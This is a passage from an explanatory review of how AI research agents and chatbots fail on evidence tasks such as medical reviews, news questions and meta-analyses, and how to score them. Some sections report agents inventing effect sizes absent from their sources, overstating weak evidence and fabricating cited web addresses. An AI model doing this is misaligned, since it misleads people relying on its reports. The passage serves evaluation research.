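To locate the failures, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of agents' searches, the pages they opened and their answers. They found synthesis failures in 18 logs and errors in retrieval or source selection in six, so at least four had both. In the synthesis failures, agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, or gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. In the retrieval and selection errors, agents opened older studies when newer and better ones were available, or chose studies of the wrong patients or treatments.

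The paper doesn't include a complete log, but it gives examples from a separate reading of 30 conclusions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, reduces both cardiovascular risk factors and cardiovascular disease itself. The Cochrane review found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with low or very low certainty. Good trials can show that a diet lowers blood pressure without showing that it prevents heart attacks. If Gemini called the evidence high-quality because of the trials on risk factors, it misjudged what those trials could establish.

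Jung and colleagues classify another example as an error in the direction of the effect, but it may be a problem of source selection. Asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, found no significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both statements could be true, because the review covered clot-removal surgery in general and pooled trials can show a benefit that individual trials did not. The agent's mistake may have been to rely on too narrow a set of trials.

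Twenty logs are a small sample, but enough to suggest that synthesis failures were common. If the sample was random, the 95% interval for their true frequency is about 70–97%, compared with 15–52% for retrieval and selection errors. The readers' classifications are a larger source of uncertainty, because Jung and colleagues report no measure of agreement between readers. They also don't break down the 20 logs by model or by whether the filter was on.

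They also write that the stronger models generally retrieved relevant evidence, "albeit with incomplete coverage". A missing trial may be the reason a conclusion is wrong, but it won't appear in the agent's log. The log shows the poor studies an agent opened, but a reader needs the full list of relevant studies to see which ones it never found. The reader can find an invented effect size just by checking the sources. Because missing studies are harder to detect, synthesis failures could look like a larger share of the errors than they are.

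In some logs, the agent retrieved the Cochrane review, which contained the correct answer, and still overstated the certainty of the evidence. This is weaker evidence of a synthesis failure than it seems, because the agent had been told not to use Cochrane reviews. An agent that relied on other sources instead was following instructions, even if it read those sources too generously.

Cochrane reviews list the studies they include, so an oracle-evidence test could give the agents exactly those studies. Without such a test, the logs show that agents often make claims their sources don't support, but not how many conclusions would have been right with complete evidence.

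### How the scoring treats unmentioned facts

The low scores are not necessarily evidence of poor synthesis, because a fact can lower an agent's precision without being false. With the filter on, the reviews supported 45.0% of o3-deep-research's facts, contradicted 6.3% and neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 48.7%. That last group includes any fact the review doesn't mention. It can also include facts that appear in the body of the review, because the model that judges them sees only the abstract and plain-language summary. Of the facts that the model judged to be either supported or contradicted, 88% were supported.

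The instructions made such facts more likely by calling for a comprehensive paragraph that discussed the strengths and limitations of the evidence and suggested further research. The agent's answers averaged about 30 facts, while the reference conclusions averaged between ten and eleven. In the invented example above, leaving out the 13 unmentioned facts would raise precision from 0.47 to 0.78 and F1 from 0.37 to 0.43 without making the answer more accurate.

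F1 rises only slightly in that example because recall is still low. With the filter on, o3-deep-research covered only 31.5% of the facts in the review authors' conclusions. Low recall is harder to excuse, because an answer that leaves out the effect on deaths, or doesn't mention that the evidence is weak, is incomplete however much else it says. But recall doesn't show which stage failed either. An agent can omit a result because it never found the trial or because it didn't treat the result as important.

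The judging is uncertain. Two doctors who labelled the agents' facts agreed on 69% of them, and the judging model agreed with each doctor about as often. In one case, both doctors accepted a statement about antibiotics for children with acute respiratory infections, but the judging model rejected it because the review used different terms for the condition and the outcome. A few mistaken "contradicted" labels could also greatly inflate the share of answers with at least one contradiction. That share was 73% for o3-deep-research with the filter on, even though the judging model marked only about one fact in 16 as contradicted.

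Jung and colleagues estimated the highest attainable score by submitting the review authors' own conclusions as answers to 100 of the questions. These answers scored 0.95, so splitting and matching facts loses little when the wording is the same. The test doesn't measure what an independent expert would score, because another team of reviewers would choose different details, some of which would count as unsupported.

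### Consumer tools and the review they may not have read

Jung and colleagues also put the same 268 questions to three tools that people use for health information. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, had an F1 of 0.522, Google AI Overview 0.384 and Google AI Mode 0.361. At least half of each tool's answers contradicted the Cochrane review on some point. No filter kept the tools from finding the reviews on the web, so the researchers infer that the tools had the information but failed to synthesize it.

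That inference confuses availability with retrieval, since a page can be online without the tool listing or opening it. The paper does not report checking whether the tools had retrieved the review. Jung's own article says the tools should have been able to "identify, retrieve, and prioritize" such sources, which is a criticism of retrieval as much as of synthesis.

If answers that cite the review contradicted it as often as answers that don't, a synthesis failure would be the more likely explanation. A citation doesn't prove that a tool read the page carefully, but it would be better evidence that the tool read it at all than the page's existence is.

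### News questions and the wrong article

Suzgun and colleagues had six commercial chatbots answer 2,100 multiple-choice questions about news that the BBC had just published in six languages. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a date or a place. Over 14 days in February 2026, accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause.

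| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or not enough | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Put its own reasoning or beliefs above the source | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
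| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The researchers classify the first two causes as retrieval errors, which together account for 71.5% of errors. Only 49 of the 12,600 answers were wrong because a chatbot misread the correct source. The chatbots rarely got such questions wrong once they had the right article.

The second cause, however, covers two kinds of mistake. One question came from a Hindi article stating that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those. Someone who had seen only the English pages couldn't have known that the Hindi article gave another figure, so this is a retrieval failure. In other cases, a chatbot answered a question about total imports with a figure for crude oil imports. A careful reader could have noticed that the source didn't answer the question.

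Errors of judgement make up between 19% and 52% of the total, depending on how many of the errors in this category are errors of judgement rather than retrieval failures. At the upper end, they would outnumber retrieval failures, which would make up 39%. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't cleanly separate the search system from the model, because the model helps to write the queries and choose the sources.

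The labels are also uncertain. All three judging models gave the same label for only 54.5% of the errors. In 9.4% of cases, each gave a different label, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. Citations from the two Gemini chatbots were redirect links that hid the page addresses, which makes it harder to check what those chatbots had read.

Suzgun and colleagues also switched off web search for the questions about the United States and Canada. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. The drop shows that the questions required current information, but not that failed searches caused the errors that remained with search on. Still, the accuracy without search and the low rate of misreading allow a rough estimate of how much each stage matters. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time when it finds the right source and 57% of the time when it doesn't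 (about the average without search), it must find the source for about 90% of questions to be right 95% of the time overall. Perfect search would then add four points to its accuracy, while perfect judgement would add less than one.

This estimate applies to well-formed questions with the correct answer among the options. On a separate day, the researchers asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open form, and accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. A chatbot can use the options to detect that it has the wrong source, because a figure that matches none of them is a reason to keep looking. The table of causes covers only multiple-choice errors, so the mix of causes may be different for the open questions that people usually ask.

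Judgement mattered much more when a question contained a false premise. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation. The options included 53%, but the correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer".

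Four chatbots scored 88–96% on ordinary questions but only 19–70% on 100 questions altered to include a false premise. GPT-5 scored lowest and noticed the false premise only 36% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed it 78% of the time but chose the correct answer only 46% of the time. Some of the altered questions may also have misdirected the search, but a chatbot that identifies a false premise and then picks an option that depends on it has made an error of judgement.

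### Choosing studies for a meta-analysis

The news and health studies both have to attribute errors to either searching or concluding, although much of an agent's work lies between the two. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores this middle stage, screening, separately. It uses 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals and records which studies the reviewers included. A system has to search 140,585 article records, screen the results against the reviewers' criteria, and write a conclusion. *MetaSyn* does not test statistical pooling, so the last stage covers only the written findings.

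Screening requires more than judging whether an article is on the right topic. One meta-analysis of time-restricted eating combined with exercise required a control group that did the same exercise. A search also returned plans for trials that had no results yet, and trials with different eating or exercise conditions. An agent that included those trials would be combining answers to different questions.

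On the 86 meta-analyses used for testing, a system that Xie and colleagues built around GPT-5.4 retrieved 79.3% of the articles that the reviewers had included. It then rejected about half of those, so its final list contained 39.3% of the reviewers' articles.

An oracle-evidence test gave a similar result. GPT-5.4 received up to 200 titles and abstracts and had to write a report naming the included studies. The table shows the average share of the reviewers' articles that the model received and the share that it listed.

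| Articles supplied | Reached the model | Listed in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from an ordinary search | 91.7% | 48.4% |
| 200, with the reviewers' articles first | 100% | 48.6% |
| Only the reviewers' articles | 100% | 48.0% |

Better search made no difference here. GPT-5.4 listed fewer than half of the articles it received, even when all of them belonged in the analysis. Copying the first 12 articles from the reordered results would have captured 74.4%.

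It is less clear that GPT-5.4 misjudged the articles it left out. With the ordinary search results, it listed about ten articles per report, while the reviewers had included an average of 19.5 that were in the collection. The list could be any length, but a model writing a whole report in one go may name only its main sources. The system with separate screening avoids this problem by deciding on each article. However, it was given only the first 500 characters of each abstract while screening, which will often end before the methods and results, so some of its rejections may have been reasonable.

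GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that ran its own searches and also used GPT-5.4, did benefit from better search results. It listed 48.8% of the reviewers' articles when its search tool put them first, up from 30.3%. It had more to gain because its searches had previously brought up only 72.3% of those articles. Search was a bottleneck for this agent, and selection became a larger bottleneck once search improved.

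Finding more of the right studies didn't clearly lead to better conclusions. Xie and colleagues labelled each meta-analysis's conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the systems matched that label in 51–62% of cases. Replacing a keyword search with one trained for this task increased the share of correct articles that three models listed by 6 to 10 percentage points. The share of matching conclusions rose by about four points for one model and fell by five and eight for the other two. With 86 meta-analyses, each score has a standard error of about five points, so these changes could be due to chance.

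### Why the weak stage depends on the task

Answering a question about a detail in a news story usually requires one article, published hours earlier and perhaps only in Hindi. The chatbot can normally copy the answer from the article, so most of the difficulty is in finding it. Reaching a Cochrane review's conclusion requires a few to several hundred publications, and the reviewers have to decide how far to trust them. Agents can find some relevant research on almost any common treatment, but they can still miss important trials or overrate the ones they find.

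| | News details | Meta-analyses | Cochrane conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources needed | Usually one | About 20 on average in the test collection | A few to hundreds |
| Difficulty of finding them | High for local or non-English stories | Moderate with a trained search tool | Unmeasured |
| Appraisal needed | Little, unless the question is misleading | Checking each study against criteria | Rating quality and certainty |
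| Largest observed loss | Missing or mismatched source | Selection of studies | Overstated or unsupported claims |

Finding sources can be the main difficulty even when they need little appraisal. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five models with built-in web search on 423 questions about obscure information. For 244 of the questions, no model answered correctly. The paper attributes these shared failures to trouble obtaining and interpreting specific sources, but cautions that the results don't show which stage failed. Another 49 questions were each answered correctly by only one model, so the other models could have reached at least some of the evidence with a different search or a better reading.

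Appraisal can be the obstacle even when search is perfect, because models that received the reviewers' own studies on MedEvidence still chose the wrong conclusion more than a third of the time. SciConBench agents have to make similar judgements after finding the studies themselves, so better search alone is unlikely to bring them close to the reviewers' conclusions. When a task needs several web pages and some calculation but little appraisal, navigation and synthesis errors can be about equally common, as they were in the DeepSynth failures.

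How researchers look for errors also affects which stage they blame. Suzgun and colleagues knew the one article behind each question, so they could easily spot an answer drawn from another source. Jung and colleagues compared whole paragraphs with expert conclusions, which makes exaggerated claims much easier to spot than missing trials. The two studies would be easier to compare if both teams had recorded, before judging each answer, which of the necessary sources the system had found.

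## Measuring and choosing models for evidence-based tasks

Testers can report results in three ways if they record, for each case, whether the system found the right evidence and whether its verdict was correct. The overall score is the share of cases with a correct verdict. Separate scores report that share and the share of cases with the right evidence. A joint score is the share of cases with both. The table shows all three for two invented models, each tested on 100 cases.

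| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and verdict right | 50 | 36 |
| Only the evidence right | 10 | 24 |
| Only the verdict right | 10 | 24 |
| Neither right | 30 | 16 |
| **Overall score** | **60** | **60** |
| **Separate scores (evidence, verdict)** | **60, 60** | **60, 60** |
| **Joint score** | **50** | **36** |

Models C and D tie on the overall score and on both separate scores. But C's verdicts are right 83% of the time when it finds the evidence and 25% of the time when it doesn't, while D's are right 60% of the time either way. D's verdicts don't seem to depend on whether it finds the evidence, so they may come from knowledge from training or from guessing. C would be the better choice for someone who has to check the evidence behind each verdict.

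The joint score separates the two models, but it can't show what needs improving. A model that always finds the evidence and then misjudges half the cases would also score 50. Publishing the four counts at the top of the table avoids this problem, because every other figure can be calculated from them.

### Joint scores in fact-checking and question answering

An early joint score comes from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a set of 185,445 claims that people wrote by rephrasing or altering facts from Wikipedia. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and mark the sentences that settle it. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Verifying it requires one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that establishes that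 this county is the most populous. A system that returns only one of these sentences hasn't shown that the claim is true.

*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition that ranked systems on this basis:

FEVER score = share of claims with the right label and at least one complete set of gold evidence

Partial evidence earns nothing. Claims correctly labelled "not enough information" need no evidence.

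Thorne and colleagues' best system chose the right label for 50.9% of claims, but its score fell to 31.9% when it also had to provide the required evidence. More than a third of its right labels came without complete evidence. A program that never looked for evidence and always answered "not enough information" would have done better on this joint score, with 33.3%, because a third of the test claims have that label and it requires no evidence.

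Some of the evidence that counted as incomplete may have been valid. The regular annotators had marked only 72% of the evidence that more thorough annotators found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one thorough annotator added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which extends the task to tables, leaves precision out of its score for this reason. It instead limits how much evidence a system may return, because otherwise a system could guarantee that it included the gold evidence by returning everything.

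Human annotators also reached correct verdicts without sufficient evidence. When Thorne and colleagues checked the annotations for 227 claims, most of the faulty ones had the right label but too little evidence to justify it, and only four had the wrong label.

*HotpotQA* (2018), the paper that introduced the question set of that name, gives partial credit instead. It multiplies the scores for the answer by the scores for the evidence:

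joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Answer precision and recall measure how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. Suppose a model answers perfectly but cites one of the two gold sentences and one wrong sentence. Its answer precision and recall are both 1, its evidence precision and recall are both 0.5, and its joint F1 is 0.5. The paper's own test model got the answer exactly right in 44.4% of cases, the evidence set in 22.0%, and both in only 11.6%. A crowd worker got both exactly right in 52.3% of cases, so a low score on this all-or-nothing measure doesn't necessarily mean poor work.

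Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, object that joint F1 can reward useless evidence. In their example, the model answers correctly and cites one of the two gold sentences, but omits the one containing the answer. It still gets half the credit, though a reader can't check the answer from what it cited. Joint F1 can also penalize useful evidence. A model that answers wrongly scores zero even if it cites exactly the sentence that misled it, although that citation would help a reader find the mistake.

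Schuff and colleagues then built a model that could answer only from the sentences it had selected, and added a training penalty for answers and evidence that didn't match. Its joint F1 was 49.0, compared with 52.5 for the model they started from, but the share of answers that lay outside the cited sentences fell from 11.6% to 1.0%. In a user study, their models made people better at judging whether an answer was correct, so choosing by joint F1 would have meant choosing the model whose answers were harder to check.

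Recent fact-checking competitions count a verdict only if its evidence scores above a threshold, which is 0.3 in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), so results depend on how the organisers score evidence. The related AVeriTeC competition switched in 2025 to scoring evidence with a language model, which splits the gold evidence into single facts and checks how well the system's evidence covers them, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains. One team rose from third place to first without any major change to its system. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the team attributes the rise partly to the new scoring, and notes that systems could raise their scores under the old method by submitting duplicate evidence.

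Joint F1 is still used for language models. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's past mistakes to improve its instructions. An early version learned only from mistakes in the answers, and its answers improved while its choice of supporting sentences got worse. An overall score would have shown only the improvement. The paper also calculates joint F1 by multiplying the two F1 scores, which can give a different number from the original formula, so joint F1 results aren't always comparable.

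### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*PhenoBench* (Sapir, Diament and colleagues, 2026) tested verdicts, reasons and evidence on the same questions. The benchmark is built on health measurements from more than 13,000 people and includes a large table of results for different prediction methods. In a side experiment, seven language models looked up and compared entries in that table. For each of 32 questions, the model had to decide whether two results were comparable under a written rule, give the reason as a code, and name the table rows it had relied on.

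Six of the seven models got every verdict right, so verdict accuracy alone could not distinguish them. The share of their answers in which the verdict, reason and evidence were all right ranged from 25% to 100%. The seventh model, Pixtral Large, got 77.1% of verdicts right and got all three right in 24.0% of answers.

The grading was strict, so some failures may be less serious than they look. A model failed a question if it understood why two results weren't comparable but chose the wrong code. A person reading the answer might overlook that mistake, but a program that acts on the code would act on the error. The questions also had only two possible verdicts, so a model could more easily be right for the wrong reason than on a task with many possible answers.

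Two Anthropic models ranked in opposite order on two other tasks in the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.4% at looking up a single result and 51.1% at selecting a method from several candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, scored 58.7% and 83.9%. With 46 lookup questions and 174 selection questions, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the selection score required the model to list the rows for all the candidates as well as choose correctly. Opus may have chosen well but left rows out, and scoring the choice and the rows separately would show whether it did.

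Some failures were errors in calling tools and had nothing to do with finding or judging evidence. Pixtral's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 27.1% to zero when it got access to the documents it needed. In 46 of 48 runs, it read the document and then wrote its next request to the tool as ordinary text, so the request never ran. Sapir and colleagues attribute this to the combination of model and software. A team choosing a model should therefore test it with the tools the model will use.

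### Pairing every retriever with every judge

Separate scores suggest which model to use for each step, but they don't show how well the models work together. A complete crossed design shows this by pairing every retriever (whatever selects the evidence) with every judge (the model that gives the verdict). RoBBR's swapping experiment left out two of these pairings. In this invented case, two models can each serve as retriever or judge, and the scores are percentages of correct verdicts.

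| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever A | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| Retriever B | 32 | 36 | 34 |
| **Average** | **36** | **42** | **39** |

Using A instead of B as the retriever raises the average score by 10 points, from 34 to 44. Using B instead of A as the judge raises it by 6 points, from 36 to 42.

The averages don't describe every pairing, because the benefit of the better judge depends on the evidence it receives. Judge B is 8 points better than judge A with retriever A's evidence, but only 4 points better with retriever B's. The difference is the interaction:

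interaction = (48 − 40) − (36 − 32) = 4 points

If the two effects simply added up, retriever A with judge B would score 39 + 5 + 3 = 47. The pair scores 48, so the interaction adds one point. Some researchers divide the interaction by two, so readers have to check which version a paper reports.

An ordinary comparison would test each model only on its own, and A would score 40 points to B's 36. It would not show that B is the better judge, or that the best combination uses A to find the evidence and B to judge it.

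Two more rows would make the table more useful. A row with gold evidence as a third "retriever" would show how much each judge could improve with perfect search. A row with the full document as the fourth would show whether selecting evidence helps at all.

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If the four scores are equally uncertain and independent, the 4-point interaction has twice the standard error of the 10-point and 6-point effects, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many cases. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 on/off combinations of four features of a RAG system. Checking the answer after the model had written it raised the quality score by 0.39. Of eleven interactions, only one had an interval that excluded zero. If no interactions existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43%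 chance of at least one such result. That interaction also shrank, and its interval included zero, when either of two other language models scored the answers.

For a team with limited time, this is a reason to start with the average effects and treat a small interaction as unproven.

### How many cases a reversal needs

To show that one model is better at finding evidence and another is better at judging it, a tester should subtract the second model's score from the first's on each task. The 95% confidence intervals for the two differences should lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. The tasks can use different scales, since only the direction of each difference matters.

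Both models should work on the same cases. Some cases are hard for every model, and comparing the models case by case removes much of the variation this causes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired difference:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same cases. The higher it is, the smaller the error.

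Suppose two models answer the same 400 cases. Both are right on 170, only the first is right on 70, only the second is right on 50, and both are wrong on 110. Their accuracies are 60% and 55%. Treating the results as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the gap, while pairing them by case gives 2.7. The paired 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so even with 400 cases a five-point lead could be chance. For right-or-wrong answers, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which uses only the 120 cases where exactly one model was right.

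Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases needed. For right-or-wrong answers, with one answer per case, it becomes:

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here, g is the gap to detect (0.05 for a five-point gap), and d is the share of cases that exactly one model gets right. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| Cases on which exactly one model is right | Cases needed for a 5-point gap |
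|---|---|
| 20% | about 620 |
| 30% | about 930 |
| 40% | about 1,250 |

Detecting a reversal takes more cases because both differences have to be detected. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting its difference and the two are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 31% more cases, or roughly 1,230 per task in the middle row.

In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and under the same assumptions a five-point gap would take about 350. These counts are much lower than those in the table because the example assumes that the tester knows each model's average score on every question, with no random variation in its answers. Running each question several times comes closer to meeting that assumption. Miller also mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for scores with a correlation of 0.5. That correlation gives a variance of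 1/12, which would reduce the 969 questions to about 730.

These figures all assume that cases are independent. Questions about the same document tend to be easy or hard together, so ten questions on one paper provide less information than ten questions on ten papers. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. RoBBR's Cochrane ratings are grouped in the same way, with all 1,680, including the training set, coming from 204 papers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true confidence interval is twice as wide as the published one.

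Testing many models also makes it more likely that a reversal will appear by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a search through all of them can turn up a reversal that isn't real. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

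A small test can also miss a real benefit. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two models 100 questions with a wrong hint and increased the number of search results from five to 20. The share of gold documents among the results rose by 8.6 points (interval 3.4 to 14.0), while accuracy rose by 0.5 points (interval −5.0 to 6.0). The accuracy data are compatible with a six-point gain, so they don't show that the models couldn't use the better results. The agents opened a gold page about as often as before, so they may never have read the extra documents.

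Two models that score almost the same overall may not be equally good. To claim that they are, a tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say two points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

### Answer formats and reference labels

A statistically secure gap in scores can still come from a test that measures the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe RoBBR's multiple-choice test of judgement as a stand-in for writing a justification. Multiple choice is easy to score, but the options reveal what to look for. A model reading a trial report might miss that the staff measuring the outcome knew who had received the drug, but if an option mentions this, the model only has to check whether it is true. The news chatbots also did much better with answer options than without them.

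The options can also make a task harder in ways that have little to do with judgement. Three of RoBBR's wrong options are real justifications that reviewers wrote about other papers. Some are so general that they would suit many trials, and Wang and colleagues found them surprisingly difficult to rule out. People checked all 906 items to make sure that the wrong options were wrong, and kept 465. That was necessary for fair scoring, but it probably removed the cases without one clearly correct justification, which reviewers who write their own justifications still have to judge.

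A tester can check whether the format matters by having the models write conclusions for a sample of the cases. Experts then grade the conclusions without knowing which model wrote each one. If the models rank differently than they did on the multiple-choice test, the written results are the better guide for a task that requires writing.

Labels made by a language model need a similar check. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and two teams of people match sentences to the points in reviewers' justifications. The two teams agreed with a kappa of 0.73, and GPT-4 agreed with them with a kappa of 0.71. On average, its labels were about as good as a person's, but its few errors could still favour models that resemble it.

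The risk is greater when the system under test supplies the reference answers. In *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026), a RAG system with all its features switched on wrote the reference answers, and people checked them against the documents. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored answers from versions with some features switched off, partly by how much of the reference they covered. The human check removes false statements, but the full system still determined which points a good answer should include. A version that found a different valid point would get no credit for it. Using references from people or an unrelated system would remove the full system's advantage.

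Experts also make mistakes in reference answers, and answers from strong models now help reveal them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers first appeared wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they examined to errors in the benchmarks themselves.

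Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model never happens to match a wrong one. If the model is truly right 60% of the time, it will score 57%, and about 7% of its apparent errors will be right answers. If it is truly right 98% of the time, it will score 93%, and about 71% of its apparent errors will be right answers. A two-point gap between two strong models could then depend mostly on which faulty references each was scored against.

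Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can introduce a new bias, because it can raise a score but never lower it. This hardly matters for the physics problems, whose numerical answers are very hard to guess. But when there are only three possible verdicts, a model will often match a wrong label by accident, so a fair check should also include a random sample of the answers marked right. A physicist can recalculate a disputed result, but a disputed risk-of-bias rating may have no single correct answer. Collecting ratings from several reviewers and reporting how often the model agrees with each is then more informative.

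### Using two models in sequence

In the invented crossed case, the combined system scores 48 when A finds the evidence and B judges it, eight points more than the better model alone. Before building such a system, a team should also test how well each model judges when given the whole document. If B scores 50 that way, having A find the evidence first only adds cost and another source of error.

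Using two models makes most sense when the material is too long for the judge to read, or too expensive for it to read in full. A cheaper model can then go through the documents and pass a small part to the judge. The fine-tuned small model on RoBBR improved mainly at retrieval, which suggests that this arrangement can work on a narrow task with stable criteria. It is less suitable for questions where deciding what is relevant takes as much understanding as reaching the verdict.

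A judge that sees only extracts can't correct the retriever's mistakes or tell whether information is missing from the document or only from the extracts. This can change a risk-of-bias rating. Suppose a trial report mentions opaque envelopes in one sentence and states two paragraphs later that they were sealed and numbered. If the retriever returns only the first sentence, the judge should answer "unclear", although the paper supports "low". A more capable judge would give the same wrong rating.

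Extracts also lose the surrounding headings, definitions and qualifications, and they can leave out whole passages, as happened in Xia's tests on multi-passage questions.

One compromise is to give the judge the whole document with the important sentences marked. Wang and colleagues tried this on 2,489 ratings from reviews outside Cochrane. Marking the sentences raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 42.5 to 44.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 40.3 to 44.5. The margin of error on each score is 2.2 points, so only Sonnet's gain is clearly larger than chance.

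Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the model that marked the sentences, OpenAI's o4-mini, was given the correct rating and told to find support for it. A judge that receives three marked sentences about missing patients can arrive at a rating of "high" without weighing them. In real use nobody knows the rating in advance, so the test would have to be repeated with a model that marks sentences without being given the rating.

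Another option is to let the judge request more text when the extracts don't contain enough to decide. This requires additional calls, and it only helps if the judge detects that something is missing. A team can test whether it does by removing one necessary sentence from the extracts and counting how often the judge requests it.

### What accurate quotations leave unchecked

Many systems show quotations beside their conclusions so that a person can check them. The most basic check is whether the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited, and two deep research agents invented 10.7%. The rate was 13.3% for the agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.5% for OpenAI's. A program can catch invented addresses and confirm that a quotation appears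 word for word on the page.

Neither check shows that the conclusion follows from the evidence. In Nandula's test on financial filings, 15% of the answers that came with a genuine quotation containing the figure were still wrong. GPT-4o's account of the envelopes was also accurate, but a checker who doesn't know that the envelopes must be sealed and numbered as well would find the quotation in the paper and accept the rating of "low".

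Programs can check part of the step from evidence to verdict. In the fact-checker built by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judging model must label how much of the claim the evidence covers and whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. A program then rejects a verdict of "supported" if the model labeled part of the claim as uncovered, and rejects a one-sided verdict if it labeled passages on both sides. When a claim is about what someone said, a second model call checks that the passages establish the speaker, the statement and the time. Any verdict that fails a check becomes "not enough information".

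Most of these rules compare the model's verdict with its own reading of the passages. They catch a model that contradicts itself, but they accept a verdict that follows from a misread passage. They can also withhold a verdict when no evidence is missing, as they did for 18 of the Wikipedia claims discussed earlier.

Human checkers can also be misled, because the system selects the evidence they see. If it accurately quotes two trials that favour a drug but omits a third that doesn't, the conclusion will seem to follow from the quotations, and reading them more carefully won't reveal the third trial.

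Misreadings and omissions need different checks. To catch misreadings, the checker can write down a verdict based on the quotations before seeing the model's, which also makes it harder to go along with a plausible answer. To catch omissions, someone has to read the full documents and, for questions that span many studies, repeat the search. Doing this for every case would cancel the time saved, but checking a random sample can show how common omissions are likely to be at most. If a checker goes through 60 randomly chosen cases in full and finds no omission that changes the verdict, the true rate of such omissions is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.
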